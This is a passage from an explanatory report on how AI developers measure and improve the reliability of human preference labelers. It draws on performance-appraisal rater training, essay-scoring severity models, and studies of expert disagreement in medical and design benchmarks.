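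Labelers and researchers disagreed mainly about what made a response harmless. They differed over whether a false answer counted as harmful and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. Ji and colleagues decided their own criteria had been too simple. They replaced a single judgment of safety with questions about 14 kinds of harm, then had labelers rank the responses in a separate step. The researchers credit this with raising agreement by about 15%, but don't say whether they mean percentage points.

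Over two months, agreement rose to 88–92%. The new criteria may not explain all of the rise, because the labelers also had more practice and the company discussed their questions with the researchers almost daily. But a developer who blamed the labelers for the low scores would have fired people for not knowing a policy that had never been written down.

Some of the policy was far from obvious. The guidelines counted false information as unsafe only if it concerned safety, law or morality. They classed as safe an example answer that wrongly said Ukraine had elected its president on January 6, 2021, though a careful labeler could easily have marked it unsafe.

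#### Agreement or approval?

The final agreement rate of about 90% with the researchers is hard to reconcile with how often BeaverTails' labelers agreed with one another. They agreed on 82% of safety labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Two labelers who each gave the researchers' answer to 90% of the same two-way comparisons would agree with each other on at least 80%.

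The batch checks may have covered mostly safety labels, or the researchers may have been approving labels they could already see. Dai and colleagues call their figure an "approval rate", which fits the second explanation. A reviewer might accept either choice in a close comparison, but would often pick the other response if they had to choose without seeing the label.

Suppose reviewers accept either answer on a third of comparisons, and labelers are right on 85% of the rest. The approval rate will be 90%. But if labelers choose at random on the close comparisons, two labelers will agree on only 66% of all comparisons. Approval may be a sensible standard for accepting work, since reviewers don't penalize labelers for defensible choices. But it is more lenient than the agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, so the figures are not comparable.

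Dai and colleagues also tested asking labelers for one overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Approval fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Agreement between labelers was 62% for overall preferences, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. Separating the questions helped, probably because labelers no longer had to decide how much danger to accept for a more useful answer.

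In Safe RLHF, the researchers decided how to weigh helpfulness against harm. They set a limit on the average harm score, and the training method maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping harm below that limit. The labels became more consistent partly because the researchers had taken over the most contentious part of the judgment from the annotators.

### Checks that need no gold label

A developer can test a labeler's consistency by showing them the same comparison twice, ideally in different sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. This takes little extra labeling and can catch someone who answers at random. But it is too imprecise to rank careful labelers. If a labeler repeats their choice 80% of the time, the standard error from 20 repeats is nine percentage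 points, the same as from 20 hidden test items.

One analysis compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts. A pair of scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100, as 20% of pairs did in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

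Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency when they found that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same annotator's scores. Annotators whose ratio was below the median counted as more consistent. They repeatedly drew five annotators from each half and from the whole pool, and compared the majority verdicts.

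Variation within a theme may be a sign of good judgment. Suppose five prompts about drugs range from a question about treating addiction to a request for a drug recipe. An annotator who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 for harm looks less consistent than one who scores all five at 90, but has probably paid more attention to each prompt's content. The uniform scores also average 40 points higher. Such differences could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful.

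The size of the effect is uncertain too. An appendix reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators was kept, and for 11 when only the less consistent half was kept. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If it is the combined figure, keeping the more consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Some close verdicts would also have flipped with a random half of the annotators, so comparing against a random half would show how much of the change came from consistency.

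Repeating an identical item is a better test of consistency, because an annotator would find it hard to justify changing their answer. Like any consistency check, though, it would miss a stable bias.

#### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several people label the same comparisons, their pattern of agreement can show who is more accurate. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter applied a statistical model to crowdworkers' judgments of word meanings in context. The model estimated how certain each final label was, and collecting the crowdworkers' data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

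A simplified version for two-way comparisons shows how this can work without gold labels. Let a be a labeler's accuracy and c = 2a − 1, so c is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If mistakes are independent, the chance-corrected agreement between labelers 1 and 2 is

k₁₂ = c₁ × c₂

With three labelers, the developer can solve for each one's accuracy. For the first,

c₁ = √(k₁₂ × k₁₃ / k₂₃)

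Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The corrected values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁ is 0.8 and labeler 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3. This requires no labels from researchers, though a researcher could take part as another labeler whose accuracy is unknown. But the method assumes that labelers make mistakes independently, which isn't true of people who share a bias.

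### Labelers who copy a language model

A labeler who pastes every comparison into a language model and submits its answer breaks this assumption badly. Suppose two labelers copy the same model, which is right 70% of the time, and a third works honestly and is right 90% of the time. The copiers always agree with each other, and each agrees with the honest labeler on 66% of comparisons. The formula estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the honest labeler's at 66%. A developer who trusted these estimates would keep the copiers and might fire the best labeler.

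Other checks can also miss annotators who copy a model's answers. Someone who copies a model with stable answers will pass a consistency test. Hidden test items will catch copiers only if the model often disagrees with the gold labels, and copying a model that matched the researchers well could raise a labeler's score. Removing annotators who rarely match GPT-4, as the AlpacaFarm project did in one case, would favor anyone who copied GPT-4.

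Answers copied from a model are a problem even when they are accurate. The developer is paying for human judgments but getting a model's, which it could have collected itself for less money. If it also uses the labels to evaluate models, it may mistake one model's bias toward its own style for evidence of what people like.

A developer can look for copying by comparing labelers' mistakes. If two people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, one will be wrong on about 20% of the items the other misses. Two people who copy from the same model will share nearly all their mistakes. Difficult items and bad gold labels also cause shared mistakes, so the developer should compare each pair's overlap with that of other pairs who labeled the same items.

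Researchers can also catch labelers who copy a language model's answers by choosing test items that popular models get wrong. A labeler who would normally get 70% of these items right has only about a 0.2% chance of getting two or fewer right out of ten, while someone copying one of the models would usually score that low. The items need verifiable answers, such as whether a piece of code runs. On a question of taste, a model's "wrong" answer may only differ from the researchers' preference, and an honest labeler's answer might differ for the same reason.

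Banning language models entirely could also lower quality, since they were among the tools that helped the annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer who allows such tools can ask labelers to record their own choice first, then what they checked and whether they changed their mind. These records would show how often the model changed their answers, although a labeler determined to copy the model's answer could invent the first choice.

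## What rater training changed in essay scoring and performance appraisal

Employers and examination boards were training people to judge alike long before anyone collected preference comparisons. In performance appraisal, supervisors rate how well employees do their jobs, and in essay scoring, readers mark thousands of scripts against a common scale. Neither field has an answer key, so researchers usually compare raters' scores with experts' scores, much as AI developers compare annotators' labels with researchers' labels. Unlike most AI developers, psychologists have often compared trained raters with untrained ones.

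### Warning raters about their habits

Early programs were known as rater-error training. In the 1940s, trainers defined common rating errors and told people not to make them. One was leniency, or rating nearly everyone favorably. Another was halo, where a rater's general impression of someone affects every separate rating, so a likable employee also gets high marks for planning and punctuality. By the 1970s, trainers had added videos, practice and feedback, and one three-day workshop still had effects six months later.

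Error training reduced leniency and halo, and most researchers assumed that this made the ratings more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, found only three studies published before 1981 that had checked, and none showed an improvement. In one, Bernardin and Pence (1980) measured how far undergraduates' ratings were, on average, from target scores set by a separate group. Error training lowered leniency and halo, but the trained raters were less accurate than untrained raters.

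Bernardin and Pence thought that trainees had learned that a respectable set of ratings has a lower average and more variety, and had started producing ratings like that. Suppose experts give a capable employee 6, 6, 5 and 6 out of 7 on four aspects of the job. An untrained rater who gives 6 for everything appears to show both leniency and halo, but is off by only 0.25 points on average. After a warning, the same rater might give 6, 4, 5 and 3, which are lower and more varied but off by 1.25 points on average.

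The rating patterns treated as errors were often partly accurate. Employers try not to hire weak workers, and some weak workers who are hired later leave, so most of the remaining employees may deserve good ratings. People who are good at one part of a job also tend to be good at others. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, reported an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rater error and measures of accuracy, so researchers could tell almost nothing about a rater's accuracy from how lenient the rater looked.

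### Teaching a standard through examples

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what good and bad performance look like. Trainees read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then rate short accounts of an outstanding, an average and an unsatisfactory employee, and give reasons for their ratings. The trainer gives and explains the correct ratings, and the group discusses any differences. OpenAI's 2020 summarization team gave its new labelers very similar feedback.

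*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested training in the standard and error training on 108 raters. Training in the standard made ratings more accurate, while error training only reduced halo. Raters who had both were less accurate than those who had learned only the standard, which is consistent with the warnings in error training doing harm.

A later experiment, by contrast, gives some support for combining the warnings with other training. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) gave 85 psychology students one of four courses or no training. The students who took the combined course came closest to the experts' ratings of how an employee did his assigned tasks. However, only 15 students took that course, and it covered everything in the other three, so the extra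 material may have helped them despite the warnings.

Two meta-analyses give the best estimates of how well frame-of-reference training works. Both report an effect size, d, which is the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among raters. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorted the research into four kinds of training and found a d of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a d of 0.50.

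If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.83 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.50 ahead of about 69%. Either gain would be worthwhile for a course that often lasts under an hour. The larger and newer estimate is probably safer to plan with.

Some of the gain may come from practice, feedback or longer training rather than from the standard itself. Stamoulis points out that in several early studies only the frame-of-reference group got practice and feedback, and that in two of them its training also lasted longer. Researchers who later used a stricter control group found that repeated practice made raters more accurate, especially with feedback. The lessons about the standard made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate.

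Bernardin and Buckley had intended the training for raters with unusual standards, whom employers would identify first. Stamoulis tested whether these raters gained more from it than raters with conventional standards, and found no such difference in accuracy. This is only one experiment, but it does not support saving money by training only the labelers who disagree most with the researchers.

### What "accurate" meant

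In nearly all of this research, a rating counted as accurate if it was close to the experts' average, which researchers called the "true score". Borman's 1977 study, *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, compared 146 students' ratings of videotaped performers with those of 14 experts. The experts agreed very closely, with a typical reliability of 0.97, and Borman took this as indirect evidence that their ratings were valid. But experts who share a bias would also agree closely. For one later set of training videos, which several studies reused, the experts were three graduate students who settled on the true scores after discussion.

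Closeness can also mean several things. The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided it into four parts in 1955:

| Measure | What a rater has to match |
|---|---|
| Elevation | The experts' average over all people and all aspects of the job |
| Differential elevation | How much better or worse each person is overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which aspects of the job people generally do well or badly |
| Differential accuracy | Each person's own strengths and weaknesses |

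Borman instead measured accuracy by correlating a rater's scores with the experts' on each aspect of the job, which ignores consistent harshness or generosity. Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on this measure more than on most others. In Stamoulis's experiment, the training improved every part of Cronbach's measure except elevation, the accuracy of a rater's average score. Raters got better at telling people apart, which matters more for preference comparisons than elevation does.

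#### The experts teach the course and mark the exam

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers measure accuracy by the experts' standard, which the training teaches to raters and the control group never sees. If the experts undervalue quiet employees, trainees will learn to do the same, their ratings will move closer to the experts' "true scores", and the researchers will report that accuracy has risen.

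Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, compared how raters organized their ideas about good performance with how experts did. Trained raters' ideas were closer to the experts', and the raters who were closest also gave the most accurate ratings. This is good evidence that the training teaches a way of thinking, not just a list of answers. It can't show whether the experts' way of thinking was right, because Gorman used experts as the standard for both the raters' ideas and their ratings.

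A few studies could compare ratings with something other than experts' opinions. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues showed raters a scripted video in which an employee worked adequately on three days and inadequately on two. The script fixed what had happened, although someone still had to decide what counted as adequate. Gorman also describes a 2002 study by Schleicher and colleagues of an assessment center, where employers observe people doing simulated work. With 122 assessors and 58 people to assess, frame-of-reference training improved criterion-related validity, meaning that the ratings better predicted a separate measure. This is the most encouraging sign in this literature that calibration does more than pass on taste. A separate measure can have its own biases, though, particularly if it is another person's opinion.

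### How examination boards keep essay readers in line

Essay-scoring programs first decide what each score means. In range-finding, a panel of experienced readers goes through real essays and agrees on examples of each score. The clearest examples become benchmark essays, which readers keep beside them with notes explaining the scores. A careful panel also picks some borderline essays, since new readers most need help telling a 3 from a 4.

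New readers study the benchmarks, practice, and then score one or more qualifying sets of essays whose scores the panel has already agreed on. Anyone who misses too many of those scores has to retrain or leave. Once live scoring starts, team leaders rescore a sample of each reader's essays and talk to readers who are straying from the standard. Programs also mix in essays with known scores, which work like hidden test items in preference labeling. Many programs have two people read every essay and add a third if their scores are too far apart.

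Clear criteria can prevent some biases even when raters aren't warned about them. Meadows and Billington's review of research on exam marking describes an experiment in which women rated work less favorably when they believed a woman had done it, but only when the criteria were vague. The review also describes a 1992 study by Shohamy and colleagues that compared English teachers with people who had no teaching background. Training made both groups more reliable, while background made little difference. If the same holds for ordinary preference comparisons, developers could worry less about labelers' qualifications and spend more on training them.

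Example responses alone may give raters much of the consistency that training is meant to produce. Davis (2014) found that in their first session, before any training and before seeing the scoring guide, people scoring a speaking test were already about as consistent as working raters. They had been given example responses, which may have been enough to show them what the scale meant.

#### Measuring a rater's severity

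Even well-trained readers differ in severity, meaning how high or low they score the same work. Essay programs often measure this with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the model adds up four influences on a score. In words, it is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

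P_k is the probability that a rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below. Step difficulty is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. All four terms are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a writer has an ability of 1.5, the essay question has a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from a score of 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0.3. For a lenient reader with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.5. The odds are therefore e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, so if the reader gives one of these two scores, it will be a 4 about 82% of the time. For a severe reader with a severity of 1.0, the log-odds are zero, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely.

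The model estimates all of these values together from everyone's scores, then corrects each writer's result for the severity of the readers who scored that writer. This works only if readers' assignments overlap. If nobody else scores the essays assigned to one reader, the model can't separate that reader's severity from the writers' ability.

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, applied the model to a test of German for foreign students. All 29 readers in the writing section were experienced teachers who had been trained and certified, and the test's organizers monitored them regularly. Their severity still ranged over 4.26 logits, about a third of the range in the writers' ability. If the most lenient reader had an 89% chance of giving an essay the higher of two neighboring scores, the most severe reader would have had an 11%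 chance.

### What training leaves behind

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) followed 16 readers of a university English placement test, half of them new to the work, who scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training. At first, the new readers were generally harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed these differences and made most readers more consistent, but readers still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each reader predictable than at making readers give identical scores.

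Lumley and McNamara had come to a similar view in 1995. They studied raters of a speaking test for health professionals across two training sessions 18 months apart and a live test that followed. Raters still differed greatly in severity after training, and their severity changed between occasions. Lumley and McNamara warned that the effects of training might not last long and suggested that raters retrain before each round of testing. In a 1996 book, McNamara advised testers to aim for consistent raters, accept stable differences between them "as a fact of life", and correct for these differences statistically.

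There is little evidence on how long the effects of rater training last. *Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that gains in accuracy can last through a two-week gap between training and rating. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019) found that a short online course greatly reduced the influence of raters' backgrounds and attitudes on their scores for spoken English, but claimed this only for the short run. A labeler may work on a project for months, so neither result is much evidence of how training affects later labels.

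Medical schools have had mixed results too. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students examine or interview patients. Most of the calibration courses used frame-of-reference methods. Some made scoring modestly more accurate or reliable, and others changed little or made examiners harsher. In one study, 18 examiners scored the same videos twice, two months apart, and even those who had received more than two hours of extra training did not agree significantly better. The benefits seemed clearest for borderline performances, which suggests focusing training on those.

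#### Drift, one reader at a time or all together

McNamara's advice depends on each reader's severity staying constant. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) found that individual readers' severity was not stable in a national English writing exam between 2002 and 2014, so their severity at one exam did not reliably predict their severity at the next. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes common versions of the model for assuming that a rater is equally severe toward everyone and that the order in which the rater scores the work doesn't matter.

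Drift can also happen within a single round of scoring. Myford and Wolfe (2009) examined essay scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. As scoring went on, some readers became more or less accurate, and others began using parts of the scale differently. A shift toward giving fewer 1s and fewer 9s would not show up in a reader's average, so Myford and Wolfe recommended tracking several statistics for each reader over time.

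Raters can also drift as a group. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* covers 45 scoring sessions of a Finnish speaking test between 2009 and 2019, with 104 raters and nearly 60,000 test takers. Overall, the raters became somewhat more lenient. Scoring could also be influenced by the lead examiners and by whether raters were trained on site or remotely. Preference labels could shift in a similar way when a team's lead researcher changes, and labelers who followed the new lead would keep a high agreement rate throughout.

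### Can judgments be valid without being reliable?

Some experts disagree for good reasons. Meadows and Billington describe a 1976 study by Husbands, who had 11 examiners from a social science department mark 15 undergraduate essays. For some examiners, the mark depended partly on how the essay's political outlook compared with their own. Husbands doubted that every essay had a single right mark, since examiners could legitimately disagree about what good work in their subject was. Frame-of-reference training would have made these examiners' marks more alike, but only by choosing one view of good work over the others.

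In her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?*, the education researcher Pamela Moss compared standardized scoring with how a university department hires a professor. Testing programs usually have readers score separate pieces of work independently, then treat disagreement as error. Members of a hiring committee read everything a candidate has submitted, bring different kinds of knowledge to it, and return to the evidence when they disagree. Moss argued that a judgment reached this way can be valid even if nobody has shown that independent readers would agree, and that insisting on agreement pushes tests toward simple tasks that are easy to score consistently.

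Testing organizations kept requiring reliability but defined it more loosely. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish together, define reliability broadly as the consistency of results when a procedure is repeated, and call for more precision when more depends on the result. Robert Mislevy, who spent much of his career at the testing company ETS, replied to Moss that reliability coefficients are only one way of describing how strong the evidence is. A committee that discusses a candidate at length still needs some idea of whether it has enough evidence for its conclusion. Consistency also matters for fairness, because a student who fails would like to know that another committee wouldn't have passed them.

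The two sides are less far apart on preference data. Discussion suits gold labels and disputed policies, where a few cases affect everyone, but it is far too slow for tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons. Decisions to hire or fire labelers affect people's work, so the argument for precision applies fully to them, even if the labels themselves can be noisy.

### What carries over to preference comparisons

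Most of the problems caused by severity disappear when people compare responses instead of scoring them. Suppose a labeler judges two responses on accuracy and brevity, gives each quality a weight, adds the results, and subtracts a fixed amount for severity. Subtracting the same amount from both responses can't change which one the labeler prefers, but labelers who weight accuracy and brevity differently can prefer different responses.

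Say response A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, and response B scores 6 and 8:

| Labeler | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Severity | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.6 | A |
| Severe | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | A |
| Prefers brevity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | B |

The severe labeler would look out of line in an essay-scoring program but normal here, and the opposite is true of the labeler who prefers brevity. Essay readers and other raters do seem to differ in which qualities they give more weight. Meadows and Billington mention a test of Japanese for Australian tour guides in which language teachers were harsher on grammar and vocabulary, and people from the tourist industry were harsher on pronunciation. The two groups probably had different priorities, though harsher marking alone doesn't prove it, since a rater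 could take a point off everyone's grammar without changing the ranking.

Comparisons therefore remove differences in severity, which training has had the most trouble removing, and leave a difference that training has some chance of changing. Elevation, one of Cronbach's four measures, drops out of a comparison too. Frame-of-reference training tends to improve raters' ability to distinguish between people, which is closer to what labelers do, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit in preference labeling, though that benefit would still be measured against the experts' priorities.

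Severity matters again when labelers have to apply a cutoff, such as when they decide whether a response is harmful or whether both responses are bad. Several AI projects have used Rasch models for judgments like these. *VetScore* (2026) estimated how sensitive each annotator was to possible harm in claims about animal health, then adjusted for this when combining their scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues, much as McNamara does, that annotators don't need to give the same answers as long as each one reads the questions consistently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of model to hate-speech ratings for evaluating language models, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to people's and language models' ratings of summaries.

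All four projects used ratings, so they don't test how well the method would work for preferences. The closest experiment to rater training for preference comparisons is the driving-game study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Both kinds of training in that study changed people's choices as intended, but only one led to better driving. Appraisal researchers, who had only experts' scores to check against, could easily have counted both as successes.

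The failure of error training is more immediately useful to know about, because developers may be tempted to fix biased labels with warnings. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, but labelers choose it in 75. A developer who notices how often they choose it, but doesn't know how often it is better, warns them not to favor length.

| | Right when the longer response is better (60 pairs) | Right when the shorter response is better (40 pairs) | Longer response chosen | Right overall |
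|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 57 | 22 | 75 | 79 |
| After the warning | 38 | 28 | 50 | 66 |

Labelers now choose the longer response exactly half the time, so the bias seems to have gone, but they are wrong much more often because they have started rejecting good long responses. A frame-of-reference approach would instead show them pairs where the extra length is useful and pairs where it is padding, and explain the difference in each case.

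Raters should train on the kind of task they will do on the job. Stamoulis describes a 1986 experiment by Pulakos in which raters learned either to evaluate behavior or to observe and record it, and each kind of training improved accuracy on the matching task. Labelers who will compare two responses should probably practice on pairs, including plenty of close ones, instead of scoring responses one at a time.

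## Physicians and other experts who know more than the researchers

Rater training depends on someone knowing the right rating. Developers hire cardiologists or tax lawyers to judge responses because these experts know things the researchers don't, so the researchers usually can't say which rating is right. An applicant who scores badly on a test based on researchers' labels may be careless, or may know more than the person who wrote the test.

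The obvious solution is to have other experts write the gold labels. How well this works depends on how often experts agree and why they disagree.

### How often HealthBench's physicians agreed

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides whether a response meets it. The physicians therefore judged one response at a time instead of comparing two, but a developer checking their work has the same problem of knowing less about medicine than they do.

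HealthBench also has 34 general "consensus criteria", which cover behavior such as referring emergencies and responding well under uncertainty. OpenAI kept these because a panel of physicians strongly agreed on them. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses them to train a model that answers health questions, calls them "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters".

Physicians agreed much less about whether a particular response met these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 such judgments, which 186 of the physicians made on 29,511 cases. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time.

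That is almost the same as the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, but less impressive. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.37, compared with 0.54 for the summarization labelers. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians range from 55% to 75%.

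Screening out unusual physicians would not have reduced disagreement much. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points. But a physician who guessed while marking the usual share of criteria as met would not stand out on a measure of leniency, so this result doesn't show that all the physicians were equally accurate.

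### Error, specialty, school of thought and taste

Experts disagree for several reasons, and a developer should respond to each one differently.

| Reason | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One physician overlooks that the user is pregnant | Pointing it out |
| Specialty | A family doctor doesn't know about a rare drug interaction | Asking a specialist |
| School of thought | Two surgeons disagree about when to operate | Better evidence, which may not exist yet |
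| Taste | One designer likes dark screens and another likes light ones | Deciding whose preference counts |

Errors can make up a large share of what looks like expert disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice. For samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements between physicians came from individual inconsistency.

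In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often when grading cases in their own specialty as when grading other cases. This is weak evidence that specialty makes no difference, because HealthBench had to guess each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases they had graded.

Physicians had separately sorted HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. More surprisingly, physicians split about as often when the medical evidence itself was unsettled (13.4% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). This is weak evidence that schools of thought hardly matter in medicine, because many of the criteria concern how a response handles uncertainty, not which treatment is best. Two physicians who would treat the same patient differently can still agree that a response should admit that the evidence is mixed.

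Missing information, which doesn't fit neatly into the table, was the clearest cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously. If someone asks about a headache without giving an age, one physician may picture a student and another a retiree, and each may be right about the patient they pictured. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the individual case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

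#### Designers and other professionals

Differences in taste are easier to see in visual design. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers compare the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by language models. On average, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time (mean kappa 0.248). They agreed most on forms (72%) and least on screens such as logins and camera interfaces (54–57%).

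If every designer had shared one standard and made random mistakes equally often on every pair, this agreement rate would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. The 20 designers would then have split 11 to 9 or closer on about 24 of the 600 pairs, but they did so on at least 106. Thirteen designers later explained their choices on these pairs. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information at once. They also disagreed about dark and light color schemes, decorative images, and whether a screen should push one main action.

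These explanations could have been rationalizations of near-random choices, since the planned 90 minutes allowed the designers only nine seconds per pair. But Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model trained on 20 times as much data from the whole group. Random choices would not have helped with prediction, so at least some of the disagreement came from stable personal taste. Calibrating these designers against a researcher would have replaced their taste with the researcher's, and there is no sign that the resulting labels would have been more valid.

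Experts still disagree when they spend more time on each judgment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work by language models with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals in the same field judged the work without being told who had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time.

This figure includes half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders choosing at random among the three answers would score 56%, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.34. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, but it also reflects how often those models lost. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who picked it at random that often would agree 78%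 of the time.

In a follow-up, other professionals reviewed comparisons in which the first grader had preferred a human's work to GPT-5's. They judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of their ratings.

#### Agreement depends on the question

Clinicians can agree almost perfectly when the question is concrete. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and agreed on whether a chatbot had given in to the patient with a kappa of 0.936. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support responses on three qualities, with weighted kappas of 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse", though the last has a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

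High agreement on concrete questions doesn't necessarily show that the judges' expertise helped. A careful reader without medical training could probably tell whether a chatbot had given in to a patient. Judging whether giving in would have harmed the patient takes more knowledge, and physicians may agree less about that.

A single reliability coefficient can also hide the disagreements that matter most. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians' ratings of how chatbots handled suicide risk with those of a language model. Reliability was about 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 when the model was added as another rater. Yet the most common disagreement between the model and a clinician was an extreme one, in which the model's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice.

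### Choosing experts without researcher labels

Most projects begin by checking candidates' credentials and interviewing them. GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks for the full benchmark.

A credential shows that someone has learned a field, but not that they will read a long response carefully or notice a mistake stated confidently. An interview can test this better if applicants have to judge a real response and explain what is wrong with it. Another expert should assess the explanation, since the researchers may not be able to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

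Peers can also take over the checking. At first, GDPval's researchers read every task to find the experts who consistently wrote good ones. They trained these experts as reviewers and promoted the best to lead reviewers, who then identified more reviewers from the pool. The researchers still influenced the panel because they chose its first members. Relying on their judgment seems reasonable for deciding whether a task is clear and complete, but they would be less able to judge whether its legal analysis is sound.

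Peer panels need more than two members to be informative. When two physicians disagree, as in most of HealthBench's disputed cases, nobody can tell which one is the outlier. Larger panels, however, penalize people with unusual knowledge. If one specialist recognizes a drug interaction that four generalists miss, the majority is wrong but the specialist loses a point. A panel should therefore read the minority's reasons before setting a gold label.

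#### Questions with answers outside the room

Some questions in expert work have answers that don't depend on the panel. An accountant can recompute a tax bill, and a programmer can run the code. In medicine, a developer can check claims against published guidelines. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) did this for the 1,135 criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, using a language model and manual checks.

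| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| Not a medical matter, such as formatting or asking for context | 150 |

A developer could build a screening test from criteria like the 881, which make up 89% of the medical criteria. The 28 contradictions don't belong in a test until someone finds out whether the physician made a mistake or the guideline is out of date. Guidelines are also partly expert opinion, so matching them is weaker evidence of good judgment than patient outcomes are.

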